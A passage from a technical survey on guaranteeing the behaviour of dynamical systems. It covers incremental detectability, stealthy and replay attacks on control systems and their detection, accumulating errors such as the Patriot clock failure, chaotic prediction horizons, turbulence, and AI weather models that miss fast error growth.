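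Even when $\gamma_x$ exists, it can be too large for the bound to be useful. If the microbe gives off a thousandth as much heat, so that $\dot{x} = -x + 0.001z$, the factor rises from 1.1 to 1,100. The system still has the property, but a coarse gap of 0.01 now allows a fine gap of 11.

Incremental IOSS has a derivative test much like the one for contraction. *Robust output feedback model predictive control using online estimation bounds* (2021) notes that, for quadratic distances and differentiable equations, the property is equivalent to a condition on tiny gaps. In continuous time, the condition is

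$$\dot{M} + MJ + J^{\top}M \preceq -2\alpha M + \rho\, C^{\top}C,$$

where $C$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs and $\rho$ is any positive number. The last term relaxes the contraction condition for gaps that show in the outputs. A gap that does not show has $C\delta = 0$ and must still shrink.

### Observability and detectability

A system is *observable* if any two different states eventually produce different outputs. It is *detectable*, a weaker condition, if any difference that doesn't show in the outputs fades over time. If the microbe gives off no heat and dies out at a rate of 0.1 per hour, its numbers can't be inferred from the temperature, so the system is not observable. But any difference in those numbers fades, so the system is detectable. For a linear system to be detectable, every mode must either show in the outputs or shrink.

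Under many of the early definitions of observability for nonlinear systems, it may take a particular input to tell two states apart, as Allan, Rawlings and Teel (2020) point out in *Nonlinear Detectability and Incremental Input/output-to-state Stability*. If the system never receives that input in normal operation, the two states remain indistinguishable in practice, even though the system counts as observable.

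For linear systems there is a simpler test, *zero-detectability*: whenever the inputs and outputs are zero, the state must tend to zero. Krichman, Sontag and Wang, in *Input-Output-to-State Stability*, explain that this is equivalent to detectability in linear systems. (The equivalence is for finitely many variables. When the state includes, say, the temperature at every point of a tank, related properties can come apart, and *From detectability of abstract linear systems to exponential output-to-state stability and back* (2026) places one of them strictly in order between the two.) In nonlinear systems it is not enough. Take

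$$\dot{x} = -x + u, \qquad \dot{z} = -z^3 + xz.$$

The second equation is the earlier example of a system that is ISS but not incrementally ISS, now with the coarse variable as its input. When $x = u = 0$, the fine variable decays to zero. But when $x$ and $u$ both stay at 1, runs that start on opposite sides of $z = 0$ separate as before, even though their coarse variables never differ.

Krichman and colleagues study the non-incremental property, IOSS, which limits the size of the state instead of the distance between two states. This example has IOSS because the size of $x$ limits the size of $z$. They prove that a system has IOSS exactly when there is a *norm-estimator*, an algorithm that uses the inputs and outputs to compute an eventual upper bound on the size of the state. Such a bound is enough for a safety case if the only harmful values of $z$ are beyond 2 in either direction, but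 not if $z = -1$ is harmful and $z = 1$ is not, because both have the same size.

### When can anyone reconstruct the fine state?

A *state estimator* is any rule that computes the full state from a starting guess, the inputs and the measured outputs. It is robustly stable if the effect of a bad guess fades and small errors in the data cause only small errors in the estimate. Allan and colleagues prove that any system with a robustly stable estimator has incremental IOSS.

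The proof uses only two runs of the system. The estimator is given the exact initial state, inputs and outputs of the second run, so it returns that run's states without error. The same data can also be treated as an inaccurate record of the first run, with errors equal to the differences between the two runs' initial states, inputs and outputs. Robust stability limits how far these errors can move the estimate from the first run's states. Because the estimate equals the second run's states, the same limit applies to the distance between the two runs' states, which gives the inequality in the definition.

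So if the fine variables fail the condition, no algorithm can reliably reconstruct them from coarse data, however much data it has. Allan and colleagues left open whether the condition is also sufficient. Knüfer and Müller (2021), in *Nonlinear Full Information and Moving Horizon Estimation*, proved that it is, for systems that move in steps. Their estimator looks for the trajectory that reproduces all past measurements with the smallest disturbances. The calculation grows with every measurement until it becomes intractable, and the practical version, which uses only a window of recent measurements, needs stronger assumptions. (Their definition works in any metric space, so it could in principle apply to symbolic states, once somebody has chosen a useful metric for them.)

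Allan and colleagues also prove that a system has incremental IOSS if and only if it has a suitable Lyapunov function, a measure $V(q,\tilde q)$ of the separation between two states that satisfies

$$V(q_{k+1},\tilde q_{k+1}) \le \eta\, V(q_k,\tilde q_k) + \sigma_u(|u_k-\tilde u_k|) + \sigma_x(|x_k-\tilde x_k|), \qquad \eta < 1.$$

This replaces a claim about all future times with a check on a single step. But the construction of $V$ takes the worst case over all inputs and all future times, which nobody could compute for most systems of interest.

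Direct searches for $V$ become intractable as systems grow. Gatke, Schiller and Müller (2026), in *Small-gain analysis of exponential incremental input/output-to-state stability*, check each component separately and then apply a small-gain condition to the connections. Their example is a train whose carriages are joined by springs and dampers, with sensors that measure only positions. Two such trains can coast at different speeds and separate forever, so the train is not incrementally stable, but the sensors would show the separation. A condition based directly on the bound between trajectories succeeds for three carriages and fails for four. A version based on Lyapunov functions succeeds for any number, so the failure at four is due to the first condition and not the train. The Lyapunov version takes only two checks because the middle carriages are all alike.

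### Disturbances that do not show

Incremental IOSS allows the fine variables to separate if the inputs differ, and an unknown disturbance is an input difference. Research on control-system security has found that an attacker can shape a disturbance so that the measured outputs stay normal while the internal state diverges. *Application of the unified control and detection framework* (2021) describes interference with a system's actuators that causes no response at the output during the observation period. The disturbance and the drifting internal state both affect the output, but their effects cancel.

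This can happen even in observable systems, according to *Robust Optimal Network Topology Switching for Zero Dynamics Attacks* (2024), which studies switching the connections of a network as a defence. Observability doesn't rule it out, because it assumes that the observer knows the inputs. For linear systems, the answer depends on the *zero dynamics*, the internal motion that remains possible while the output stays at zero. If that motion is unstable, the state can diverge without showing in the output.

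Under incremental IOSS, if the outputs do not change, the gap in the full state still ends up no larger than $\gamma_u$ evaluated at the size of the largest disturbance. The gap can grow without limit only if the disturbance does, so actuators with a maximum force can produce only a bounded gap. That bound could be far above the level at which something breaks. Unmodelled physics is unlikely to keep the outputs unchanged through exact cancellation by chance, but an adversary who knows the system well might.

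*Strong nonlinear detectability and moving horizon estimation for nonlinear systems* (Guo, Moreno and Streif, 2025) proposes a stricter property that deals with unknown inputs directly. It allows an estimator whose error stays bounded even when these inputs are unbounded.

### Replayed sensor data

All these bounds also assume that the outputs are genuine. In a replay attack, an attacker records normal sensor readings and later feeds them to the control centre while sending harmful commands to the plant. The usual detector compares the readings with an estimator's predictions and raises an alarm if they differ too much.

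*A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (Chen, Cecilia and colleagues, 2026) shows that convergence can defeat this detector. If the estimator has incremental ISS with the readings as its input, the replayed readings bring its predictions back to the ones it made when those readings were recorded. The mismatch between readings and predictions then returns to its normal level, so any alarm sounds only in the short period after the replay begins.

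Their remedy is a *watermark*, a small varying signal that the controller adds to its commands. Replayed readings contain the response to an old watermark, which does not match the current one. Chen and colleagues design the watermark using two incremental gains. The first is a lower bound on how strongly a difference between watermarks shows in the estimator's predictions, and the second is an upper bound on how much the watermark disturbs the plant. They maximize the first while keeping the second below a chosen limit.

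They tested the method on a simulated single-link robot arm, with the replay starting after 70 seconds. Without a watermark, the detector never reached its alarm threshold. They then ran 1,000 simulations with a watermark from a chaotic system and 1,000 with one that switched at random between two values.

| Watermark | Limit on plant disturbance | Detected, initial design | Detected, optimised design | Average delay, optimised |
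|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaotic | 4 | 100% | 100% | 1.9 s |
| Random | 4 | 100% | 100% | 0.7 s |
| Chaotic | 1 | 87.4% | 97.3% | 8.3 s |
| Random | 1 | 69.5% | 99.6% | 6.0 s |

Optimising the watermark together with the controller and estimator helped most when the permitted disturbance was small. Even then, the slowest detections took almost 30 seconds, which may be too late to protect a fast machine. The analysis also assumes the attacker knows nothing about the system or the watermark.

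### Harms that the metric does not register

Suppose the sensors are honest, the inputs are known and $\gamma_x$ is small. Incremental IOSS then bounds a distance in a chosen metric, and some harms barely change that distance. Let the fine state be the temperature at every point of the tank, and let the metric be the root-mean-square difference over the tank's volume. A pocket that fills a millionth of the tank and is 100 degrees too hot contributes only

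$$\sqrt{10^{-6} \times 100^2} = 0.1 \text{ degrees}.$$

A proof that the real tank stays within 0.1 degrees of a harmless one therefore does not rule out a pocket hot enough to decompose the product. If every pocket fills at least a millionth of the tank, its excess temperature is at most 1,000 times the distance, but no such factor exists if pockets can be arbitrarily small. The engineer could detect a pocket of any size by using the largest temperature difference as the metric, but would then have to prove the bound in that metric. Neither metric detects a poisonous by-product that forms at normal temperatures.

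An engineer who knows which quantity is dangerous can bound it without bounding the whole state. Muntwiler, Köhler and Zeilinger (2023), in *Nonlinear Functional Estimation*, define *functional detectability*, which replaces the distance between full states on the left of the inequality with the difference in a chosen function of the state. They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a stable estimator of that function to exist. In a linear system, the condition allows an unobserved mode to grow if it doesn't affect the chosen function. In their example, a power system's total load is detectable even though its full state is not.

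Functional detectability holds for the microbe that gives off no heat if the only danger is overheating, but fails if the danger is the microbe itself. It also fails for the robot with a hidden obstacle in the survey by Wang and colleagues, if the output is the robot's position and the chosen quantity is its distance from the obstacle. Two worlds with the obstacle in different places produce the same positions until the robot hits something, but the difference in the robot's distance from the obstacle does not fade.

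## What happens when differences neither shrink nor grow on their own?

The difference in the robot's distance from a hidden obstacle does not shrink, and neither does a temperature difference between two perfectly insulated tanks. Control theorists call this *marginal stability*. Each small error leaves a permanent difference, so repeated errors add up.

### Totals, conserved quantities and clocks

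The simplest example is an *accumulator*, $x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k$, which keeps a running total of its inputs. Odometers, bank balances and stock records work this way. If the real system's update differs from the model's by $d_k$ at each step, the gap $e_k$ between their states follows $e_{k+1} = e_k + d_k$, so it is a running total of the errors.

Physical conservation laws can also keep differences constant. A sealed vessel that starts with an extra gram of material keeps the extra gram. Systems with conserved quantities "cannot possibly be contracting", as Davydov and Bullo put it, because their trajectories always depend partly on where they started.

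The third common case is the *phase* of a regular oscillation, its position within the cycle. A good oscillator corrects its own amplitude, so a swing that is slightly too large returns to the normal size. Nothing corrects the phase, because the same equations apply whether a cycle starts late or on time. *Joint Phase Noise and Channel Estimation for OTFS* (2026), on radio transmission, therefore models the phase of a free-running oscillator as a running sum of random errors.

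Many of these systems are *weakly contracting*, which means that the distance between two trajectories never grows in some metric. The robustness bound for contracting systems still applies, with $(1-e^{-\alpha t})/\alpha$ replaced by $t$, its limit as the contraction rate $\alpha$ falls to zero:

$$\|x(t)-y(t)\| \le \sqrt{\frac{\overline{m}}{\underline{m}}}\,\Big[\|x(0)-y(0)\| + Dt\Big].$$

Very slow contraction is hardly better than none over short periods. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the factor that multiplies $D$ after 100 units of time is 95, compared with 100 without contraction.

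Jafarpour, Cisneros-Velarde and Bullo (2020), in *Weak and Semi-Contraction for Network Systems and Diffusively-Coupled Oscillators*, proved that a weakly contracting system whose equations do not depend on time either has a resting point and every trajectory stays bounded, or has no resting point and every trajectory is unbounded. A tiny constant error can turn the first kind of system into the second. The insulated tank, $\dot{x} = 0$, rests at any temperature, but an error of 0.001 changes its equation to $\dot{x} = 0.001$, which has no resting point.

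### Constant and random errors

As in the insulated tank, a constant error $b$ per step adds up to $bN$ after $N$ steps. Independent random errors $d_i$ partly cancel. If each has mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the square of their total is the sum of the $N$ squares $d_i^2$, which average $\sigma^2$ each, and the products $d_id_j$ with $i \neq j$, which average zero. The total therefore has mean square $N\sigma^2$ and typical size $\sigma\sqrt{N}$.

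Real errors often have both a random part and a constant part, and the constant part eventually dominates, however small it is. The last column below combines random errors with a constant error a hundredth of their size.

| Steps | Constant error of 0.001 | Random errors of 0.001 | Random 0.001 plus constant 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 10 |

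Astronomers meet this problem when they simulate planets. The total energy should stay constant, but the computer rounds every number it stores. In *WHFast*, Rein and Tamayo (2015) found that rounding in other programs of the same type made the energy error grow in proportion to time. They removed this trend by improving the calculation of orbits and the conversions between coordinate systems. With small enough time steps, the remaining errors were random and grew with the square root of time, a pattern astronomers call Brouwer's law.

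Abbot, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Simple physics and integrators accurately reproduce Mercury instability statistics*, used this program to simulate five billion years, in one set of runs with a fixed step of 3.16 days. That is about 580 billion steps. If each step changed the energy by one part in $10^{16}$, errors of the same sign would add up to about six parts in 100,000, while independent ones would typically total less than one part in ten billion. (This applies to the energy. The planets' positions are chaotic, and errors in them grow much faster.)

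An error that varies over time can do more harm than a constant error of the same size. In the frictionless oscillator $\dot{x}_1 = x_2$, $\dot{x}_2 = -x_1$, every state moves round a circle, and two copies stay the same distance apart. Adding a constant error of 0.01 to the second equation moves the centre of the circle by 0.01, so the gap between the systems with and without the error, started from the same state, never exceeds 0.02. But if an error of that size rotates in step with the oscillator, it always pushes in the direction of the existing gap, which grows as $0.01t$.

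Errors grow faster when one accumulator feeds another. Velocity accumulates acceleration, and position accumulates velocity, so a constant acceleration error $b$ causes a position error of $\tfrac12 bt^2$. A navigation system that relies on an accelerometer with an offset of 0.001 metres per second squared is wrong by 1.8 metres after a minute and by 6.5 kilometres after an hour. A gap in velocity makes the gap in position grow even without further errors, so the system isn't weakly contracting in any metric with fixed limits, and the bound $Dt$ does not apply.

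### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery on duty there did not engage it. According to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a US General Accounting Office investigation for Congress, the battery's computer was searching the wrong part of the sky.

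After the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer calculated a *range gate*, the area where the missile should appear next, and ignored everything outside it. The computer used the missile's velocity and the time of the last detection to calculate this area. The system's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, so the computer had to multiply the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, just as one third does in decimal, so the computer's 24-bit registers truncated the value.

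Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out that the stored value was too small by a factor of $1 - 2^{-20}$, or about one part in a million. Each tick of the clock therefore contributed an error of

$$0.1 \times 2^{-20} \approx 0.000000095 \text{ seconds}.$$

The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, so the calculated time was 0.3433 seconds behind. The count of ticks was exact, and the error came from the multiplication, but the result is the same as for an accumulator that loses 95 billionths of a second at every step. GAO gives the consequences for the range gate:

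| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The shifts correspond to a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere for Scuds, the shift at 100 hours would be about 575 metres, which is still far too large.

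But the slow clock alone does not explain the failure. As Skeel points out, tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. If both times come from the same slow clock, nearly all of the error cancels, and the interval is wrong by only one part in a million. Here the cancellation failed because programmers had added a more accurate conversion of clock time, to cope with fast ballistic missiles, but had not inserted it everywhere it was needed. The computer then subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, so the difference contained the whole error accumulated over 100 hours. An accumulated error can be harmless for years, until someone changes which quantities the system compares.

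Two weeks before the attack, Israeli data had shown the Army that the range gate shifted by 20% after eight hours. The Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%. The shift was proportional to time, so this would happen after about 20 hours. GAO found that Army officials never used the data to calculate that limit. They assumed that nobody ran the batteries that long, partly because the Patriot's designers had expected it to move every few hours. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long was too long. Corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

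The tracking error kept the battery from trying to intercept the Scud, but correct tracking might not have saved the soldiers, since Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

### Contraction towards a set or an orbit

A system can be marginally stable in one direction and contract in all the others. Suppose two connected tanks exchange water at a rate equal to the difference between their contents, and let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the model errors. The gaps between model and reality obey

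$$\dot{e}_1 = -(e_1-e_2) + d_1, \qquad \dot{e}_2 = (e_1-e_2) + d_2.$$

Subtracting the equations shows that $e_1 - e_2$ contracts at rate 2. Adding them shows that $e_1 + e_2$ changes at the rate $d_1 + d_2$, with nothing to reduce it. If the model puts slightly too much water in one tank and equally too little in the other, with $d_1 = 0.01$ and $d_2 = -0.01$, each tank ends up off by 0.005. If both errors are 0.01, each tank is off by 10 after 1,000 units of time. An engineer can prevent this accumulation by making the model conserve water exactly, as the real tanks do.

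Jafarpour and colleagues call this behaviour *semi-contraction*. They measure gaps with a *semi-norm*, which works like an ordinary length but can be zero for some nonzero gaps. Here, $|e_1 - e_2|$ is a semi-norm that stays the same when both tanks change equally. If a system contracts in a semi-norm, and gaps with a semi-norm of zero always keep a semi-norm of zero, the measured distance between any two trajectories shrinks exponentially.

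Semi-contraction says nothing about the ignored direction, where trajectories can even run away. Jafarpour and colleagues give the example

$$\dot{x}_1 = -x_1, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = x_1x_2^2.$$

Every trajectory approaches the line $x_1 = 0$ while it exists, and every point on that line is a resting point. But a trajectory that starts at $(1, 1)$ has $x_2 = e^t$ and never comes to rest. Starting at $(1, 0.99)$, the trajectory settles at $x_2 = 99$, while from $(1, 1.01)$ it reaches infinity after 4.6 units of time. To rule this out, Jafarpour and colleagues also require the system to be weakly contracting in an ordinary norm. If the ignored direction consists entirely of resting points, every trajectory then converges to a resting point, which can depend on where the trajectory starts.

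In an oscillating system, gaps along the direction of motion do not contract, and that direction turns as the state moves. Two runs on the same orbit, one slightly ahead of the other, never converge. In *Transverse Contraction Criteria for Existence, Stability, and Robustness of a Limit Cycle*, Manchester and Slotine (2012) therefore apply the contraction condition only to gaps perpendicular to the motion, as measured by the metric $M$, and call this *transverse contraction*. Their proof joins two trajectories by a curve, as before, but may speed up or slow down each point along its own path. This removes gaps along the motion, so only sideways gaps need to shrink. In a closed, bounded region that trajectories never leave, all trajectories then converge to a single orbit or resting point. Manchester and Slotine used the test to prove that a simplified model of a jet engine settles into stable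 oscillations over a range of settings where it has no stable resting point.

Under a bounded disturbance, the state stays within a bounded distance of the orbit, but its timing error can keep growing. Let a state circle at radius $r$ and angle $\theta$, with $\dot{r} = 1 - r$ and $\dot\theta = 1$. If the model error is at most 0.01 in each equation, the real radius ends up within 0.01 of 1. The angle can drift by 0.01 radians per unit of time, so after 314 units, or 50 turns, the real state and the model's can be on opposite sides of the circle. Even if the angle equation is exact, the angle can drift just as fast when the speed depends on the radius, as it does with $\dot\theta = r$ and a constant radius error of 0.01.

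Whether a drift in timing matters depends on the specification. Proving that a robot arm never reaches more than a metre from its base requires only the arm's distance from the orbit. If two arms take turns in the same space, the proof must account for their relative timing, because a drift of half a turn could put both arms there at once.

### Leaks, resets and outside references

Even a weak restoring effect stops errors from adding up without limit. Suppose each step removes 1% of the gap and adds a new error $d_k$, so that $e_{k+1} = 0.99e_k + d_k$ with $|d_k| \le D$. The limit $D/(1-a)$ from the cooled tank, with $a = 0.99$, then keeps the gap within $100D$. If $D = 0.001$, a constant error adds up to at most 0.1, whereas without the restoring effect it would reach 1,000 after a million steps. The typical total of independent random errors levels off at about 7 times their individual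 size.

The leak has to exist in the real system as well as in the model. An engineer can add one to the insulated tank by removing some insulation, so that any excess heat escapes to surroundings of known temperature. Adding a leak to a stock record would make the record wrong, because the actual stock does not shrink with it. If the recorded total fell by 1% every day, the record would omit half of the original stock after 69 days.

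An outside reference can restore contraction without erasing useful information. A *phase-locked loop* compares an oscillator's phase with that of a reference oscillator and adjusts the first oscillator's speed to reduce the difference. If the loop removes 1% of the difference per step, the difference from the reference is again capped at $100D$, but the oscillator follows any drift in the reference.

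A reset removes the accumulated error all at once. Restarting the Patriot took 60 to 90 seconds and set its clock back to zero. With a restart every eight hours, the range gate would have shifted by at most 55 metres. This guarantee depends on the operators restarting the system on schedule, so a verifier has to model both the schedule and the time during each restart when the battery cannot track anything.

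### Guarantees for a fixed duration

Without a leak, reset or reference, a verifier can still prove that the system is safe for a stated time. If the distance never grows in the ordinary metric, the initial gap is at most $e_0$ and the proof leaves a margin of $r$, the guarantee holds until

$$T = \frac{r - e_0}{D}.$$

For the insulated tank, with a margin of half a degree, an initial gap of 0.1 degrees and an error of at most 0.001 degrees a minute, $T$ is 400 minutes. For the Patriot, the largest tolerable clock error was 0.0687 seconds, and dividing by $2^{-20}$ gives the figure its users needed, 72,000 seconds, or 20 hours.

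If the errors are random, the guarantee can last much longer. Suppose the tank starts with no gap, and its errors are independent and normally distributed, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.001 degrees a minute. After 10,000 minutes the typical gap is 0.1 degrees, and the chance that it has ever exceeded half a degree is about one in a million. But a constant error of 0.0001 degrees a minute would add one degree in that time. An engineer who averaged 100 measurements of the error could easily miss it, because the average would be uncertain by about the same amount.

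## What happens when small differences grow?

When a system magnifies differences, a more accurate model only slightly extends the period over which a guarantee holds. In the reacting tank with $a = 1.1$, each thousandfold improvement in the model's accuracy keeps the prediction valid for only about 72 more steps.

### The prediction horizon

The *Lyapunov exponent* $\lambda$ is the average exponential rate at which a very small difference between two trajectories grows or shrinks. If the difference is $\delta_0$ at the start and $\delta(t)$ at time $t$, then

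$$\lambda = \lim_{t\to\infty}\,\lim_{\delta_0\to 0}\,\frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{\delta(t)}{\delta_0}.$$

A system with several variables has several exponents, and the largest one usually dominates, because almost every small difference has some component in the fastest-growing direction. If the largest exponent is positive and the trajectories stay bounded, the system is *chaotic*.

In a contracting system with rate $\alpha$, no exponent is above $-\alpha$. The insulated tank's exponent is zero. A negative exponent does not guarantee contraction at a useful rate, though. It is an average over infinite time, so differences can still grow a lot temporarily, as in the earlier matrix example, where they grew 37-fold.

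While a difference is small, it grows roughly as $\delta_0e^{\lambda t}$. If the largest acceptable error is $\Delta$, setting $\delta_0e^{\lambda T} = \Delta$ gives the *prediction horizon*

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}.$$

If a pointer on a dial doubles its angle at every step, it moves from 50 degrees to 100, then 200, then 400, which is the same position as 40. Small angles between two pointers also double, so $\lambda = \ln 2$ per step. An initial error of $10^{-10}$ radians reaches 1 radian after about 33 steps. Measuring the initial angle a million times more precisely delays this by only 20 steps, to about 53.

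A model error has much the same effect as a wrong starting state. If the model's error is at most $D$ per step, the formula from the first section with $a = 2$ bounds the gap by $D(2^k-1)$ after $k$ steps. With $D = 10^{-10}$, this bound again reaches 1 after about 33 steps, even if the engineer knows the starting angle exactly.

The formula for $T$ is only a rough guide, because most chaotic systems magnify differences faster in some states than in others. Aurell, Boffetta and colleagues (1996) point out in *Predictability in the large* that the formula also assumes that $\Delta$ is itself small, and that it can fail completely in systems with many time scales.

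### Differences cannot outgrow the attractor

Two pointers on the dial can never be more than half a turn apart, so the difference between them cannot grow without limit, though popular accounts often describe chaotic systems that way. Once the difference is large, it rises and falls as if both positions had been picked at random, and averages a quarter of a turn.

A bounded chaotic system settles onto an *attractor*, the set of states among which it keeps moving. Differences grow until they are about as large as the attractor. The order of the limits in the definition therefore matters, because if $\delta_0$ were held fixed while $t$ increased, the measured rate would tend to zero.

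Past the prediction horizon, a detailed forecast can be worse than always predicting the long-run average. Once the forecast is unrelated to the true state, its mean squared error is twice the variance of the state, while predicting the average gives an error of only one variance. But the attractor may lie entirely within safe limits, and a verifier might be able to prove this without predicting where on it the system will be.

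### When smaller scales move faster

The logarithmic formula still allows a forecaster to predict as far ahead as they like by making the initial error small enough. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that this is impossible for some fluids, because two slightly different states become as different as randomly chosen ones within a finite time that "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, point out that Lorenz's proposal contradicts the logarithmic formula.

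Small eddies in a turbulent fluid turn over faster than large ones. An eddy's *turnover time* is its size divided by the typical difference in velocity across it. In Andrei Kolmogorov's 1941 theory of turbulence, that velocity difference is proportional to the cube root of the eddy's size $\ell$, so the turnover time is proportional to $\ell/\ell^{1/3} = \ell^{2/3}$. An eddy half as large as another therefore turns over in about 63% of the time.

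Suppose an error starts in the smallest eddies and takes about one turnover time to spoil the prediction at each scale before moving up to the next. If the largest eddies have turnover time $\tau_0$ and each scale is half the size of the last, the whole climb takes

$$T \approx \tau_0\,(1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + \cdots) = \frac{\tau_0}{1-2^{-2/3}} \approx 2.7\,\tau_0.$$

*Renormalization-group perspective on spontaneous stochasticity* (Mailybaev and Moriconi, 2026) gives this sum for a general exponent. The sum stays finite even with infinitely many scales. If eddies of every size had the same turnover time, each halving in size would add another $\tau_0$ and the logarithmic formula would apply again.

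The table compares the time gained on the dial, where the initial error shrinks, with the time gained in the turbulent fluid, where the forecaster observes ever smaller eddies.

| Improvement | Extra time on the dial | Extra time in the fluid |
|---|---|---|
| First thousandfold | 10 steps | $1.69\,\tau_0$ |
| Second thousandfold | 10 steps | $0.017\,\tau_0$ |
| Third thousandfold | 10 steps | $0.00016\,\tau_0$ |

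### Growth rates that depend on size

The ordinary Lyapunov exponent misses this effect because it describes only infinitesimal differences. Aurell and colleagues therefore studied a *finite-size Lyapunov exponent* $\lambda(\delta)$, the average growth rate of a difference that already has size $\delta$. To estimate it, a researcher can measure the average time $\langle\tau\rangle$ that a difference takes to grow from $\delta$ to $r\delta$, with $r = 2$ for example, and divide $\ln r$ by that time. Since $\dot\delta \approx \lambda(\delta)\,\delta$, the horizon becomes

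$$T = \int_{\delta_0}^{\Delta}\frac{d\delta}{\lambda(\delta)\,\delta}.$$

With a constant $\lambda$, this is the logarithmic formula again. In turbulence, the typical velocity difference across an eddy is proportional to the square root of its turnover time, so the growth rate follows an inverse-square law, $\lambda(\delta) = c/\delta^2$. The integral is then

$$T = \frac{\Delta^2-\delta_0^2}{2c}.$$

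As $\delta_0$ shrinks to zero, $T$ rises only to $\Delta^2/2c$. An initial error of a tenth of $\Delta$ already gives 99% of that limit.

Real fluids have a smallest eddy size, below which viscosity smooths the motion. Differences smaller than the velocities of those eddies grow at a constant rate, so in principle the logarithmic formula applies to them, but the rate is enormous. Valadão and colleagues consider a wind of 10 metres per second with eddies a kilometre across, for which $\tau_0$ is 100 seconds. By their formula, $\lambda$ is about 300 per second. Within this regime, extending the forecast by 100 seconds would require dividing the initial error by about $10^{13{,}700}$. The random motion of molecules would swamp the difference long before it became that small.

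Valadão and colleagues checked these growth laws in a *shell model*, a simplified model of turbulence with one variable for each scale. They used 23 scales at one viscosity and 28 at a viscosity a hundred times lower. The smallest differences grew faster at the lower viscosity, but larger ones followed the same inverse-square law at both viscosities. When two copies started identically but received different molecular noise, the difference between them also came to follow that law.

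In one study, a tiny difference was introduced at scales smaller than the smallest eddies. Viscosity first shrank the difference, in some cases by several orders of magnitude, before it grew exponentially. A test that ended while the difference was shrinking would have suggested that the system was contracting.

### Randomness that survives vanishing noise

If weaker noise and finer scales don't extend how long a system can be predicted, the system can behave unpredictably even with exact equations and a known starting state. Physicists call this *spontaneous stochasticity* when the outcome stays random in the limit where both the noise and the viscosity vanish.

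Mailybaev and Moriconi prove that a model can have predictable probabilities even when its starting state does not determine its future. The state at each scale of their model changes twice as often as the state at the next larger scale. At each change, the model adds in the state of the next smaller scale and applies a standard chaotic rule, Arnold's cat map. With infinitely many scales, infinitely many different futures satisfy the equations from the same starting state. If the model instead stops at some smallest scale and receives random noise there, every outcome has a definite probability. As the smallest scale shrinks, these probabilities converge to values that are the same for any noise with a probability density. A forecaster could therefore know the odds without knowing the details of the smallest scale.

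The effect can also occur without a fluid. Tuteri and Freitas (2026), in *Designing turbulence through hierarchies*, simulated a chain of rigid pendulums in which each link has half the length and mass of the one before. They drove the largest links and gave the joints friction and the thermal noise that comes with it. From each of 64 starting states, they ran 128 copies that differed only in this noise. The differences spread from the smallest links to the largest in about 0.3 of a large-link period. Reducing the friction weakens the noise, but it also makes smaller, faster links active, and these amplify the noise more quickly. They have not yet tested the strict limit, which requires ever longer chains.

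The evidence for real fluids is less complete. In *Spontaneous stochasticity in the fluctuating Navier-Stokes equations on a logarithmic lattice*, Ortiz, Campolina and Mailybaev (2025) simulated the standard equations of fluid motion using a sparse set of wavelengths, and found that the probabilities of large-scale motions converged as viscosity and noise decreased. Mailybaev and Moriconi still regard spontaneous stochasticity as a research programme for the full three-dimensional equations.

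### What AI weather models leave out

In physics-based weather models, tiny differences grow quickly in areas of rising, condensing air and affect even planetary scales after about two weeks. AI weather models, which learn from records of past weather, now rival or beat physics-based models on many measures of accuracy. Selz and Craig tested one of them, Pangu-Weather, in *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* (2023) and found that it completely failed to reproduce the fast initial growth.

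Later models have not solved the problem. *Can AI-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) tested several, and none reproduced the growth in a physically consistent way. Some showed neither fast early growth nor a limit to prediction, and others showed both only because of numerical noise. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four models that generate a range of possible forecasts. Differences moved to larger scales over time in all four, as they should. Only one model, NeuralGCM, began with differences small enough to test the fast growth at wavelengths near 400 km, and it failed that test, which used a single starting date.

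These models are still chaotic. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, added small random errors to the starting states of GraphCast, another AI weather model. The differences shrank at first, then doubled about once a day from day 3 until they saturated. If doubling stayed steady, each thousandfold reduction in the initial error would delay saturation by about ten days. On Lorenz's account, such reductions would soon stop extending forecasts of the real atmosphere.

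In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the missing growth to training data that omit small, fast motions. They trained networks with the same design on a standard test system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, had a Lyapunov exponent about one-eighth of the correct value. A network trained on the full data reproduced the fast growth, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

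They found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which has separate networks for steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Small differences grew only slowly in the 24-hour network, and its forecasts were useful for 9.3 days. They grew fast in the one-hour network, but its forecasts were useful for just 2.0 days. Part of that loss may have another cause, since the one-hour network takes 24 times as many steps and generates small-scale variation that its training data barely contain.

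The missing growth may even help everyday forecasts. A network can learn the average effect of small motions without following each one. Measurement errors are also still large enough to limit forecasts more than the butterfly effect does. *HealDA* (2026) distinguishes two ways machine learning can slow the growth of forecast errors: reducing model error and artificially damping variation.

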